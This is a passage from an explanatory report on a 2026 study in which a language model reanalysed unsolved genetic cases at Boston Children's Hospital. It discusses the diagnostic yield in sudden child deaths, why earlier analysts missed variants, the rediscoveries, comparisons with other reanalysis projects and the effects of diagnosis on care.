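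Until such evidence exists, the case cannot meet the study's definition of a diagnosis. GeneBe lists 26 *S1PR1* variants from ClinVar, none with a named disease. Without an established link between the gene and a disease, reviewers would normally classify the deletion as a variant of uncertain significance, even if a laboratory confirmed it.

With a confirmed diagnosis, doctors can usually name the disorder, estimate the risk to future children and offer relatives a test. The *S1PR1* deletion does not yet justify any of this. A brother or sister could have the deletion and never develop vitiligo, or develop vitiligo without the deletion.

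Brownstein told the panel that she had contacted the scientist who first cloned *S1PR1* and that they were investigating further. In the latest public update, on August 27, 2026, Spichak reported that research was under way into whether the variant causes vitiligo. Brownstein hopes that it could lead to a new treatment. Fingolimod and similar drugs already act on the receptor, but they reduce the number of receptors on T cells, so they could be the wrong treatment if the deletion causes vitiligo by weakening the receptor.

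## Two children who had died suddenly

The remaining two diagnoses came from the study's largest group, 200 children who had died suddenly without an evident cause. The yield was 1.0%, the lowest of the four groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.6%. No public account, including OpenAI's, names the gene or condition in either case or gives the children's ages or the circumstances of their deaths. One or both diagnoses could be among the study's seven rediscoveries.

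### How investigators look for a cause

Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics (SUDP) combines two older categories. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby in the first year of life. After the first birthday, doctors call it sudden unexplained death in childhood (SUDC). *De novo mutations in childhood cases of sudden unexplained death* (Halvorsen, Gould and colleagues, 2021) reports about 1,400 SIDS deaths and 400 SUDC deaths a year in the United States. Most of the children die before they are six months old, usually during sleep.

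A death belongs in this group only if it remains unexplained after a full investigation. In the United States, medical examiners and coroners are responsible for the investigation. A pathologist performs an autopsy, examines tissue under a microscope and tests for drugs and poisons. Investigators also note where and how the child was sleeping and collect medical records. Not every child gets all of this. Puckelwartz, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of damaging epilepsy and cardiac genetic variant burden*, studied 211 sudden deaths from a national registry. About 96% of the children had an autopsy and about 91% a scene investigation.

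Pathologists may also accept a cause of death on weak evidence. Halvorsen and colleagues studied 124 deaths, 40 of which pathologists had originally attributed to causes such as infection or an abnormal heart rhythm. Two of the researchers reviewed the autopsy reports and found too little evidence for the stated cause in each of the 40 cases.

An inherited heart rhythm disorder can kill a child whose heart looks normal at autopsy. DNA testing could reveal the disorder, but Richard Goldstein, a pediatrician at Boston Children's Hospital, said investigations of sudden deaths in children had mostly been "insulated from developments in modern medicine like genomics", according to The Hospitalist.

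### Robert's Program and the likely source of the cases

Goldstein co-wrote the NEJM AI paper and directs Robert's Program on SUDP at Boston Children's Hospital, which investigates deaths for bereaved families and does research, concentrating on children under three. The hospital says the program treats SUDP as an undiagnosed disease. Specialists in genetics, neurology, cardiology, metabolism and pathology review each case, assist the medical examiner and assess the risk to the family's other children.

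OpenAI does not report where the 200 cases came from, but Robert's Program is the most likely source. Its researchers had already sequenced DNA from hundreds of children. Some families came to the program on their own or through a doctor, and medical examiners in Massachusetts and San Diego provided other samples.

The source matters because the 2026 study counted a diagnosis only if the clinical team had given the family the result. *The role of sodium channels in sudden unexpected death in pediatrics* describes 73 of the program's earlier cases. For 42 of them, the researchers had no DNA from the parents and could not contact the families. If the 200 included cases like these, the study could not have counted some of them as diagnoses, however strong the genetic evidence.

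### Earlier genetic studies

The program's largest earlier study, which Hyunyong Koh, Alireza Haghighi and colleagues published in 2022, covered 352 children. According to CURE Epilepsy, which helped fund it, the researchers focused on 294 genes that could plausibly be involved in sudden death. Boston Children's Hospital's *Sudden, unexplained child deaths often have a genetic cause* reports that 37 of the children (11%) had variants that probably contributed to their deaths. Many of the variants were in genes for heart, metabolic or neurological disorders. Two children had genetic syndromes that were undiagnosed while they were alive and that doctors had not previously linked to sudden death.

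Two studies from late 2025 report higher figures. Pries, van der Crabben and colleagues reviewed deaths in the Netherlands (*Genetic evaluation of sudden unexpected death in infants and children*, 2025). Kingsmore, Bandoli and colleagues sequenced DNA from the dried blood spots that California keeps after newborn screening (*Genome x Environment analysis of Sudden Unexpected Infant Death unveils etiologic heterogeneity*, 2025).

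| Study | Children tested | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's Hospital | 352, mostly infants | Variant that probably played a role | 11% |
| Halvorsen and colleagues | 124, average age almost three, with both parents | Variant that contributed to the death | 9% |
| Puckelwartz and colleagues | 211, half of them about four months or younger | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in a heart or epilepsy gene | 5% |
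| | | Such a variant that might explain the death | 1% |
| Pries and colleagues | 102, selected from 275 deaths | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant | 23% |
| | | Variant that contributed to the cause of death | 13% |
| Kingsmore and colleagues | 212 infants | Probable genetic cause | 16% |
| | | Probable or possible genetic cause | 57% |
| Jaech and colleagues | 200 previously unsolved cases | Confirmed diagnosis returned to the family | 1% |

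Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Puckelwartz and colleagues found pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in 11 children, but only three had a variant that might explain the death. Four others had the same variant in *TTR*, a gene whose best-known disease affects adults. The remaining four each had one damaged copy of a gene that generally causes disease only when both copies are damaged.

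Large deletions and duplications show even more clearly that a harmful variant may not be the cause of death. In *Copy Number Variation and Structural Genomic Findings in 116 Cases*, Brownstein, Douard and colleagues (2022) found pathogenic changes of this type in five of 116 children who had died suddenly. One was a baby girl who lacked both copies of *TTC29*, a loss that makes men infertile. Two other babies were carriers of recessive disorders, and a fourth had a deletion linked to short stature. Only the fifth child's deletion, in *NRXN1*, a gene linked to autism and seizures, was a plausible lead to the cause of death.

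In the Dutch study, doctors ordered genetic tests when a child's history or examination suggested a genetic disorder, which makes a positive result more likely. Of the 13 children whose genetic result helped explain the death, 11 also had other findings that pointed to a cause. Among the 36 children whose deaths standard examinations had not explained, a genetic result helped explain two, or about 6%. These 36 are the closest match to SUDP, although only 22 of them had an autopsy.

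Kingsmore and colleagues used the broadest criteria. Nearly all of their "possible" causes were variants of uncertain significance, which the Boston study would have rejected. They interpreted the genomes using the features listed on death certificates and the general term "death in infancy". They also included 22 deaths that officials had certified as accidental suffocation or strangulation in bed. So their 57% is better read as the share of infants with a rare variant worth investigating than as the share who died of a genetic disease.

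Halvorsen and colleagues offer evidence that depends less on judging each variant. They selected 137 genes linked to heart or seizure disorders and calculated how many protein-altering *de novo* variants should occur in them by chance. They expected 1.25 among the 124 children and found seven. The excess of almost six suggests that *de novo* variants in these genes contributed to about 5% of the deaths, though one of the seven could be a coincidence.

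### Why the yield was lowest in this group

The 1% yield is consistent with the earlier 11%, because all 200 cases had already been analyzed at least once without a diagnosis. The earlier Boston study explained 37 of 352 deaths and left 315 unexplained. If the 200 cases came from that unexplained group, a 1% yield across all 315 would add about three diagnoses, raising the total from 37 to 40, or from 10.5% to 11.4%.

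Many of the remaining deaths may have no single-gene cause. Researchers generally attribute SUDP to a combination of vulnerabilities in the child and outside risks, such as exposure to tobacco smoke or sleeping face down. In Brownstein and colleagues' study of 116 children, about 30% of those with a recorded sleeping arrangement were sharing a sleep surface when they died. Of the infants who died in their sleep and whose position was known, 43% were face down. A variant might make a baby less able to survive such conditions but not be enough to cause death on its own, and reviewers would struggle to classify it as pathogenic.

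The genetic causes also vary widely. Kingsmore and colleagues found rare variants linked to 144 genetic disorders in 121 infants, and only one gene, *TTN*, recurred among the probable causes. Because so few deaths are linked to each gene, a reviewer has little published evidence to compare with a new case.

These cases were also difficult because the model had to match variants with a patient's recorded features, and a baby who dies at four months has few. The child may have been too young to show epilepsy, an obvious developmental delay or the facial features of a genetic syndrome. Only three of the 116 children in the deletion study had ever had a febrile seizure, a convulsion brought on by fever. Among the older children whom Halvorsen and colleagues studied, 37% had had at least one seizure, nearly always with a fever. But febrile seizures are common in young children and rarely lead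 to death, so even a history of them is a weak clue.

Puckelwartz and colleagues had the same problem with a different AI tool, which also ranked variants using Human Phenotype Ontology terms. They lacked detailed clinical information, so they used the same general terms for every child, including "sudden death", "cardiac arrest" and "seizure". These terms fit many genes and cannot distinguish one child from another. The Boston packets may have been more detailed, since Robert's Program collects autopsy findings and family histories, but OpenAI does not describe what they contained for this group.

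Confirmation can also be harder after a death, because the clinical laboratory can't ask the patient for another blood sample and depends on whatever tissue or blood was stored. Puckelwartz and colleagues excluded 15 of their original 230 cases because sequencing failed and no more of the sample was available.

### What a diagnosis can do after a death

There is no public information about what the results meant to the two families in the Boston study or whether any relatives were tested. Evidence on the uses of such a diagnosis comes from other families.

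Parents almost always want to know why their child died and what it means for their other children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. Many blame themselves. A genetic explanation can show them their child had a hidden vulnerability, but it may not remove all doubt if the baby also slept in a risky position. Robert's Program counsellors can sometimes reassure parents that their child most likely died peacefully. Even without an answer, Goldstein said, "we can tell families that we've looked as hard as possible."

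Testing the parents' DNA shows whether the child inherited the variant. For a dominant disorder, as with the chromosome 22 deletion, each sibling's risk of having the variant is 50% if a parent has it and usually very low if neither does. A healthy parent with the variant may also be at risk.

The exception is when a parent has the variant in only some cells, including some eggs or sperm. Halvorsen and colleagues traced one child's variant in the epilepsy gene *SCN1A* to such a parent. Across all the genes they examined, 130 variants were either *de novo* or inherited from such a parent, and five of these (about 4%) were inherited.

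The result can also guide medical checks for relatives. One of the Dutch infants had a pathogenic variant in *KCNQ1*, a gene linked to long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to recover electrically after each beat. A sibling with such a variant can have regular heart checks, avoid medicines that make the condition worse and, if necessary, take drugs that lower the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Siblings who don't have it can usually stop having checks for that condition. An electrocardiogram alone cannot reliably show which siblings have the variant, because some people with it have normal recordings.

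Doctors often recommend screening relatives even when they have no genetic explanation for a death. Pries and colleagues report that specialists advised heart or genetic screening for relatives in 54 of the 102 cases, about four times the number in which a variant helped explain the death. A diagnosis would let many such families replace repeated general checks with one DNA test. The benefit is smaller for an epilepsy gene, because doctors can treat a sibling who has seizures but have less to offer one who has the variant and has never had a seizure.

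*Prospective use of genomics in the evaluation of sudden cardiac death* describes a set procedure that Britain's National Health Service uses to reach relatives. A coroner's officer directs the family to a specialist heart clinic, where a coordinator, typically a nurse, arranges testing of stored tissue and draws up a family tree to identify the parents, siblings and children who need checks. *Structured postmortem genetic counselling and testing in sudden unexplained death* reports pathogenic variants in six of 46 people tested after death in a Dutch programme for young adults. Their families received counselling and advice on follow-up based on relatives' own DNA tests. Most of these people were adults whose autopsies had suggested inherited heart or blood vessel disease, so the results may not carry over to infants.

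When the variant is known, parents who want another child can have testing done before or during pregnancy, or have the baby tested at birth. Testing at birth leaves time to start heart monitoring or treatment before the months when most sudden infant deaths occur. Without a known variant, doctors have to base their advice on family history and general precautions, such as placing the baby on its back to sleep.

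If doctors blamed a harmless variant for a child's death, a sibling who tested negative for it might stop having heart checks while still carrying the real cause. Pries and colleagues also warn that uncertain results can mislead and burden bereaved families. The Boston study's strict definition probably led to fewer diagnoses in this group, but it reduced the chance that a family would make decisions based on the wrong gene.

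## How long the families had searched, and why the answers were missed

No public source lists how long each of the 18 families had searched for a diagnosis. OpenAI gives a figure for only one patient, Kyra Benton, who waited nearly 20 years. For the other 17, the main clue is the age of the archive their cases came from.

Researchers linked *HSPB8* to muscle disease only in 2016, so for roughly half of Benton's search, no published research would have led an analyst to the answer. After that, an analyst could have found it if a laboratory had already sequenced her DNA.

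Stav Rones, who may not be one of the 18, spent at least eight years finding out that his condition was genetic. Catherine Brownstein told the OpenAI panel about a 91-year-old man who had waited even longer. The Manton Center diagnosed him with a condition that his family had had for three generations, but his case is not linked to the study.

The archive of unsolved cases had built up over 10 or 15 years, but its age does not show how long any one family searched. Some families had probably seen doctors for years before they joined, and others may have joined shortly before the study. When a child dies suddenly, the search usually begins only after the death. In seven cases another institution had already made the diagnosis, so those families may have stopped searching before the model analyzed their data.

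### Why published averages are shorter

Spichak puts the average time to diagnose a rare disease at almost five years, about a quarter of Benton's wait. The host of the OpenAI panel said six to seven years, without naming a source. Neither says when the count starts. For Rones, counting from the first symptoms instead of from the first suspicion of a genetic cause adds at least eight years.

An average time to diagnosis also leaves out everyone who is still waiting. Suppose four patients are diagnosed after one, two, three and six years, and a fifth is still undiagnosed after 19 years. The average for the diagnosed patients is three years. If the fifth is diagnosed a year later, the average rises to 6.4 years.

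Most people in a research archive are like the fifth patient. People whom an ordinary test can diagnose have little reason to join, and those who get an answer after joining leave the unsolved group, so the people who remain have been searching the longest.

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme supported by the National Institutes of Health, is a closer comparison. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a study of 90 of the network's patients, whose median search lasted 7.6 years. All of them had a final diagnosis by the time of the study, so this figure also omits people who were still searching.

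### Delays before sequencing

A long search can begin before anyone sequences the patient's DNA. Alan Beggs told the OpenAI panel that laboratories could once examine only a few genes at a time, so doctors had to guess which to test. He said insurers had been slow to pay for genome sequencing, although it now costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan.

The patient also has to reach someone who suspects a rare disease. Spichak, citing a report, attributes this problem partly to insufficient physician training. Brownstein said she knew from her relatives' experience that medical teams can keep patients out of research. She said the Manton Center lets people refer themselves for this reason.

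These delays can add years to a family's search, but they do not explain why the 376 cases were unsolved, because in every case a laboratory had already sequenced the DNA and somebody had looked at the result.

### Variants that analysts saw but did not recognise

The best evidence on why diagnoses are missed after sequencing comes from a much larger project, run by a consortium called Solve-RD. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) describes how the consortium reanalysed data from 6,004 families whom earlier testing had not diagnosed, and found a diagnosis for 506 of them. For 461 of the variants responsible, all changes to one or a few DNA letters, the researchers worked out why nobody had previously identified the variant as the cause.

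| Why earlier analysts had not identified the variant | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gene entered the standard catalogue of genetic disorders only after the start of 2018 | 67 | 15% |
| The gene was known, but the variant's ClinVar entry was new or had changed since 2018 | 117 | 25% |
| ClinVar listed the variant as pathogenic, but it did not seem to fit the patient well enough | 70 | 15% |
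| The gene was known, but the variant was not in ClinVar and Solve-RD's experts had to classify it | 207 | 45% |

Only about one in seven of these variants was in a newly recognised disease gene. A smaller study, *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination*, found a similar pattern when researchers reanalysed 553 cases. They solved 33, eight through new entries in the catalogue. In the other 25, the earlier data processing had missed the variant.

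Both results suggest that analysts could have found many of the answers sooner. But the Solve-RD figure probably understates the role of new discoveries, because the researchers counted a gene as new only if it entered the catalogue after 2017. A gene first linked to disease in 2015 would count as known, even if a hospital had first analysed the case in 2012.

New discoveries may therefore matter more in the Boston archive, where some cases are very old. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a study of Australian genetics services, reports that the catalogue gains about 200 entries a year. At that rate, an analyst who examined a case 10 years ago lacked about 2,000 of today's entries. Some of the 18 diagnoses depended on discoveries made after the case arrived.

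An earlier analyst may have seen Benton's variant and set it aside because of the imperfect match, as happened with 70 of the Solve-RD variants, but no source records whether anyone did.

Public databases already classed several of the 18 patients' variants as harmful, but OpenAI does not report how old those entries were. The earlier analysts could not have used recent entries, but if the entries were old, somebody had either missed them or decided that they did not fit the patient.

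Updated databases can also overturn a diagnosis. As researchers sequence more of the general population, they find that some suspected variants are too common to cause a rare disease. A solved case can therefore become unsolved again, and the family may have to restart its search.

### Variants that the first test did not look for

Among the Boston cases, the 22q11.2 deletion is the clearest example of a variant missing from the standard list.

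In the European project, Laurie and colleagues used additional software to look for large deletions and duplications, repeat expansions and other changes that standard analysis often misses. These searches led to diagnoses for 87 of the 6,004 families (1.4%), and about half of the variants were deletions or duplications.

One patient came from a family with many signs of an inherited condition that causes bowel polyps and cancer. The family history and a comparison of the relatives' DNA pointed to the gene *APC*, but routine testing had found nothing. The patient was missing about 200 DNA letters from the gene, and the test had no probe for that spot.

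Another patient was a 58-year-old man who had developed trouble walking at 42. His disease occurs only when both copies of the gene *B4GALNT1* are damaged. One of his copies had a single changed letter, which ordinary analysis can detect, and the other was missing about 10,000 letters. An analyst who found only the small change would have concluded that he was just a carrier. The researchers confirmed the diagnosis by showing that his blood had low levels of the fatty molecules that the gene's enzyme helps to make.

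The Boston team did not systematically look for changes like these, so its remaining unsolved cases probably include some. If the European rate of 1.4% applied to the 176 cases outside the sudden-death group, two or three of them would have such a change, including the one with the 22q11.2 deletion that the model found. This estimate is rough, because the two projects had different patients and Boston may have already checked some of its own for large deletions.

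### The shortage of time for a second look

Reanalysis can fix many of these problems, but Laurie and colleagues write that clinics and laboratories do not routinely reanalyse old data because it takes time, money and specialists from several fields. Beggs told the OpenAI panel that the team had examined many of the cases years ago and had not had a chance to revisit them with new information.

The hospital had kept checking the Boston cases, however. Brownstein told NBC News that it routinely screens its patients' genomes against newly identified disease genes and often finds nothing. This screening can catch a clear variant in a newly linked gene, but it is less likely to help if the gene has been known for years and the difficulty is deciding whether an unusual patient fits. Deciding that requires a person to read about the gene and compare the new patient with the published ones.

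The European project needed little expert time per case. Its software narrowed each case to an average of about nine variants, and experts spent 4.8 minutes on each variant, or 42.8 minutes per patient. That comes to about 4,300 hours for all 6,004 families, or roughly eight and a half hours for each of the 506 diagnoses. At the same pace, reviewing the Manton Center's roughly 2,000 undiagnosed families would take about 1,400 hours, most of a working year for one person.

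That would be manageable once, but the literature keeps changing, so the work would have to be repeated. The estimate also leaves out the time to build the software, standardise the records and confirm the results. More than 300 people took part in the European project. A model that does the first reading could make repeated reviews more practical, if experts can check its reports quickly.

### The seven rediscoveries

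Sometimes a family already had a diagnosis that the researchers did not know about. A clinic might order a new test years after the family joined a research study, find the cause and tell the family but not the research team. The research record would still list the patient as undiagnosed.

OpenAI explains that symptoms, test results and family history can be stored in separate databases that use different patient identifiers, formats and vocabularies. Linking them is difficult, and privacy rules can make it harder.

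OpenAI states that the seven rediscoveries are part of the 18 diagnoses, and NBC News also counts them among the Manton Center's diagnoses. But the paper's abstract lists rediscoveries as a secondary output and reports the seven in a separate sentence, so a reader could take them as additional to the 18.

| | If the seven are among the 18 | If they are additional |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses new to everyone | 11 of 376 (2.9%) | 18 of 376 (4.8%) |
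| Cases in which the workflow led to a correct diagnosis | 18 of 376 (4.8%) | 25 of 376 (6.6%) |

OpenAI's version is more likely to be right, because its wording is explicit and OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper. The abstract's phrase "new local diagnoses" also makes sense if some diagnoses were new only to the Boston team. If so, the yield of diagnoses new to everyone is 2.9% (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 5.2%).

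Benton is almost certainly one of the 11, because she had no diagnosis until the Manton Center called. No public source identifies the seven patients, shows how long before the study they were diagnosed, or confirms that all their families already knew.

The rediscoveries are useful evidence about the model because the team did not know these answers and so could not have adjusted its instructions to produce them. It could have done so with the solved cases used for testing. When the model and an outside clinic independently reached the same diagnosis, each finding made the other more credible.

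But the two may not have been fully independent. Clinical laboratories often submit the variants they find to ClinVar, and the model's variant table included ClinVar classifications. A laboratory that had diagnosed one of these patients could have submitted the variant, and the table would then have included that laboratory's classification. OpenAI does not report whether this happened.

The archive's list of unsolved cases was also out of date, since at least seven of the 376 (1.9%) already had a diagnosis from elsewhere. At the same rate, nearly 40 of the center's roughly 2,000 undiagnosed families would already have a diagnosis that its researchers did not know about. The number could be higher, since the model may have missed other such cases.

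Brownstein told NBC News that rediscoveries still matter because "when new treatments do come online, we can find the patients right away". A research center can't invite people to a trial for their disease if it has recorded their disease as unknown. An accurate record also keeps analysts from working on a case that is already solved. However, better record sharing or regular calls to each family could bring the same benefits without reanalysing genomes.

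### How the yield compares with other reanalysis projects

The Boston yield of 4.8% is at the lower end of other projects' results. The review of Australian practice cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, in which reanalysis led to a diagnosis for 10% of unsolved patients (95% confidence interval 6 to 13%) after a median of about two years. The table shows individual projects.

| Project | Cases or families | Diagnosed | Share |
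|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-RD, search for known pathogenic variants | 4,411 | 120 | 2.7% |
| Jaech and colleagues (Boston) | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |
| *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination* | 553 | 33 | 6% |
| Laurie and colleagues, systematic reanalysis | 6,004 | 506 | 8.4% |
| The same families, with additional expert review | 6,004 | 755 | 12.6% |
| Genome sequencing study of 744 families | 744 | 218 | 29% |

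The mix of patients explains most of the gap between Boston and the main European result. More than half of the Boston cases were sudden deaths, which the European project did not include as a group. Among people with neuromuscular diseases, Laurie and colleagues diagnosed 6.3% by systematic reanalysis, compared with 6.6% in Boston. Among people with neurodevelopmental disorders or malformations, they diagnosed 8.5%, compared with 10.0% in Boston. At the European rates, the Boston team would have made about 12 diagnoses in these two groups. It made 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

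The European researchers got these results with conventional software and expert review, so the comparison does not suggest that the language model found many more answers than a well-organised team would. But the comparison is not entirely fair to either team. The European team also looked for large deletions and repeat expansions, which the Boston team did not do systematically. However, the European team had DNA data from both parents in only 22% of families, while most of the Boston cases included it. The Boston count also probably includes the seven rediscoveries.

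The lowest figure in the table helps show how much reasoning the model needed to do. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data*, an earlier part of Solve-RD, used an automated search for rare variants already known to be pathogenic. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per case for experts to check, and they solved 120 cases. A similar search might have found the Boston diagnoses whose variants were already in public databases, but not the 22q11.2 deletion.

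The 29% comes from Wojcik and colleagues' *Genome Sequencing for Diagnosing Rare Diseases* (2024), which reports on families who got new genome sequencing, while the Boston team mainly reused old data. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children*, a review that summarises the Wojcik study, notes that only 474 of the 744 families had already had an exome test without a result. The other 270 had had less thorough testing, which left more for the researchers to find.

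Some of the 8% of families who needed the new sequencing had variants deep in non-coding DNA, and others had complex rearrangements or repeat expansions. Boston Children's Hospital's *Making genome sequencing a first-line test in rare disease* reports the same percentage in a second group of 78 families in Germany. Some of the 358 still-unsolved Boston cases may also need a new test.

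## What the diagnoses changed for treatment, prognosis and care

Nobody has counted how many of the 18 patients received different care after their diagnosis. OpenAI states that the researchers did not measure changes in care. They considered a diagnosis complete once the clinical team had given the family the result. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the hospital appears to have published a follow-up.

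Jaech and colleagues describe the gain in diagnostic yield as "clinically relevant" in their abstract. That is fair because families received confirmed results they could act on. But Jaech and colleagues do not mention a changed medicine, an avoided test or a health outcome there, so the abstract does not show that any patient was medically better off.

### Reported and possible effects

The table separates effects that patients or researchers have reported from those that genetic diagnoses can have in general. Stav Rones is in the third column because no source places him among the 18.

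| Possible effect | The 18 patients | Other Manton Center participants | General evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific treatment | No report | No report | Exists for a minority of genetic diseases |
| Different monitoring | No report | No report | Calcium and heart checks for the 22q11.2 deletion |
| Clearer prognosis | Little for Kyra Benton | No specific report | Depends on how many similar patients doctors have described |
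| Access to trials | No report | Rones is able to connect with a company developing a drug for his condition | A boy with a severe muscle disease joined a gene therapy trial |
| Family planning and testing of relatives | No report | Rones valued it for family planning; a 91-year-old man's whole family got the result | A boy's diagnosis led to diagnoses in his mother and brothers |
| End to further tests | No report | No report | Likely if the result explains all the symptoms |
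| Name and community | Benton | Rones | Possible for most patients |
| Support at school | No report | No report | The same boy's family gained access to it |

### Treatment and monitoring

Alan Beggs told the OpenAI panel that a genetic diagnosis leads to a specific therapy for "a small subset of patients today." He was speaking about patients in general and gave no figure. If the share were one in 10, one or two of the 16 patients outside the sudden-death group would be expected to have a specific therapy, and there would be nearly a one in five chance that none did. The lack of a public example is not surprising.

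A diagnosis can lead to treatment, for example when a disorder leaves the body short of a substance that doctors can supply, or when knowing the gene helps them choose between existing drugs. A diagnosis can also end a treatment. A patient whose inherited muscle disease looked like inflammation may be able to stop taking drugs that suppress the immune system. None of the genes or conditions that OpenAI names has an established treatment that corrects the genetic fault, but OpenAI leaves at least 13 of the 18 diagnoses unnamed.

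One reanalysis finding from the European Solve-RD project could matter for treatment. Laurie and colleagues describe a person with seizures and an uneven face and legs, who had a variant in the gene *PIK3CA* in only some cells. Such variants make a growth signal overactive. In 2022 US regulators approved alpelisib, a drug that blocks this signal, for patients with severe overgrowth caused by *PIK3CA* variants. The drug would not suit everyone with such a variant, but doctors would have little reason to consider it without the genetic result. The Boston team did not systematically look for variants present in only some cells, so it could have missed a case like this.

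Changes in monitoring are probably more common than new treatments, because monitoring only requires doctors to know which problems to look for. Among the Boston patients, the child with the 22q11.2 deletion is the clearest candidate for such a change. A patient with a truncating *TTN* variant would also have a reason for regular heart scans. But a recommendation changes care only if doctors were not already following it. Benton was already on a ventilator, and the child with the deletion had known heart problems. Researchers would have to compare each patient's care before and after the diagnosis to find out what changed.

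### Prognosis and access to trials

Beggs told the OpenAI panel that a diagnosis gives everyone some information about their future. How much depends on how many people with the same condition doctors have followed. Suppose they have described 10 patients and none has developed heart disease. Doctors still could not rule out a substantial risk, because even if the true risk were 26%, a group of 10 would have no cases about one time in 20. In a group of 60, a true risk of about 5% would produce no cases equally often.

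Published cases may also be unrepresentative, since doctors are more likely to investigate and write up severe ones. Predictions are least reliable for patients like Benton, whose symptoms only partly match the published descriptions.

A genetic result can matter more for joining a trial. MDA Quest's *New myotubular myopathy clinical trial may lead to safer gene therapy* describes Stevie, a boy born in 2017 with myotubular myopathy, a severe inherited muscle disease. He needed a ventilator and a feeding tube. Doctors diagnosed him from a muscle biopsy at two months and told his parents that his life expectancy was 29 months. His mother found a gene therapy trial, and he enrolled after a genetic test confirmed the diagnosis.

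The biopsy had already identified Stevie's disease. But gene therapy typically supplies a working copy of one gene, so researchers need to know that this gene is the faulty one. Trials can also be dangerous. Four boys died in an early gene therapy trial for this disease.

The closest reported parallel among Manton Center participants is Rones's chance to connect with a drug company, but no source reports that he has done so or joined a trial. The newest experimental treatments for Benton's disease are still being tested in cells and mice.

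### Relatives, further tests and practical support

A diagnosis can benefit relatives even when the patient's own treatment stays the same. For example, Laurie and colleagues found an APC deletion in a family with bowel polyps and cancer. Relatives with the deletion need regular bowel examinations, while those without it can usually avoid them.

Spichak describes a boy named Antony, whom doctors in Ottawa diagnosed with the very rare Chung-Jansen syndrome when he was 10. A different AI tool had flagged him while searching health records for children who may need genetic testing. Further testing showed that his mother and brothers had the same condition. According to the project's manager, the biggest benefit for the family was access to school resources they previously could not get.

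Antony's story shows that a diagnosis can have value beyond any new drugs it leads to. Schools, insurers and public agencies may ask for a named condition before they provide support, even if the child's needs are obvious. This could matter for the ten patients in the Boston neurodevelopmental group, but no source reports whether any of them gained such support.

A diagnosis can also spare patients further tests. Brownstein and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man who could have avoided most of his tests if he had been diagnosed early. His nerve disease began when he was 10. In 2017 and 2018 he had two panels of gene tests, a test for Kennedy's disease and exome sequencing. Genome sequencing and a reanalysis followed in 2021. The researchers then spent a year reviewing his case with long-read sequencing, RNA sequencing and an analysis of his mitochondrial DNA, but he still had no definitive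 diagnosis.

However, a diagnosis can replace one set of tests with another. A person with the 22q11.2 deletion may no longer need tests to find the cause, but will need regular checks for its effects. The total could go up or down. The Boston researchers did not measure costs either.

### Between the finding and the patient's doctor

Even a good genetic finding may take a long time to affect care. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate pilot at Boston Children's Hospital that used a purpose-built scoring program, rather than a language model, to reanalyse data from 2,144 patients. After two rounds of expert review, the team sent findings on 42 patients to their doctors, who thought 33 of the findings were likely to explain the patient's illness. The table shows what had happened to those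 33 by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

| Status | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant | 1 |
| Received a report of an uncertain variant that was likely to help their care | 5 |
| Still in progress | 15 |
| Variant already known from research but missing from the medical record | 5 |
| Lost to follow-up | 5 |
| Had died | 2 |

So far, only the first patient would have met the 2026 study's definition of a diagnosis. The causes of delay were mostly practical. In 24 of the 42 cases, the team had to find a doctor other than the one originally responsible. Some patients also needed a new sample or their insurer's approval for another test.

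Of the five patients whose variants were already known from research studies, three had received their results through those studies. But a doctor who relied on the hospital's record would not have seen those results, so they might not have affected treatment.

The 18 patients in the 2026 study had passed many of these obstacles because the clinical team had returned every result. But many are now adults, and some may see doctors at other hospitals. Their care can change only if those doctors receive the result and know how to use it. Rockowitz and colleagues report that some potential diagnoses in their pilot had implications for treatment, but they do not say how many, and they leave the effect on patients to future work.

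### What a published rate suggests

Brownstein and colleagues cite a study by Fung and colleagues that did count changes in care. It followed 104 people who had exome sequencing. The first analysis diagnosed 43 of them, and reanalysis of 46 undiagnosed people added 12 diagnoses, for a total of 55. Doctors changed how they looked after 72.2% of the people with a diagnosis.

This percentage matches 39 of 54, so it probably covers nearly everyone with a diagnosis, most of whom got theirs from the first analysis. It cannot cover only the 12 people diagnosed by reanalysis, because eight of 12 would be 66.7% and nine would be 75%. If it is 39 of 54, the 95% confidence interval is about 59 to 82%.

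The rate would give 13 changes in care across all 18 Boston patients, but two had died, which leaves 16 patients and about 12 changes. Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, and any change in those patients' care may have come from the earlier diagnosis. Nine to 11 living patients had a diagnosis that was new to everyone, depending on whether the diagnoses of the two children who had died were rediscoveries. The rate would give about six to eight changes for these patients.

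The range of six to 13 is still only a rough illustration, mainly because it depends heavily on what counts as a change. Brownstein and colleagues do not explain what Fung and colleagues counted. Researchers can count a new drug, a referral, an extra scan or a cancelled test. If they also count genetic counselling, nearly every diagnosis could qualify. A rate of 72.2% is therefore compatible with Beggs's statement that only a small subset of patients get a specific therapy.

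The patients also differed. Reanalysis solved 26% of Fung and colleagues' cases, compared with 4.8% in Boston, which suggests that the Boston cases were harder or had already had more scrutiny. Harder cases may involve rarer conditions, for which doctors have fewer guidelines. Age also matters, because a treatment that could prevent damage in an infant may do little for an adult who already has it. Doctors often change the care of people with long-term illnesses even without a new diagnosis, so without a comparison group, researchers have to judge which changes the diagnosis caused.

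Researchers can also describe the changes patient by patient. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* covers the clinic's first 100 cases and explains how patients with a diagnosis were treated and managed. The clinic's team solved or possibly solved about a quarter of those cases. A similar account of the Boston patients would be more useful than a rate taken from elsewhere.

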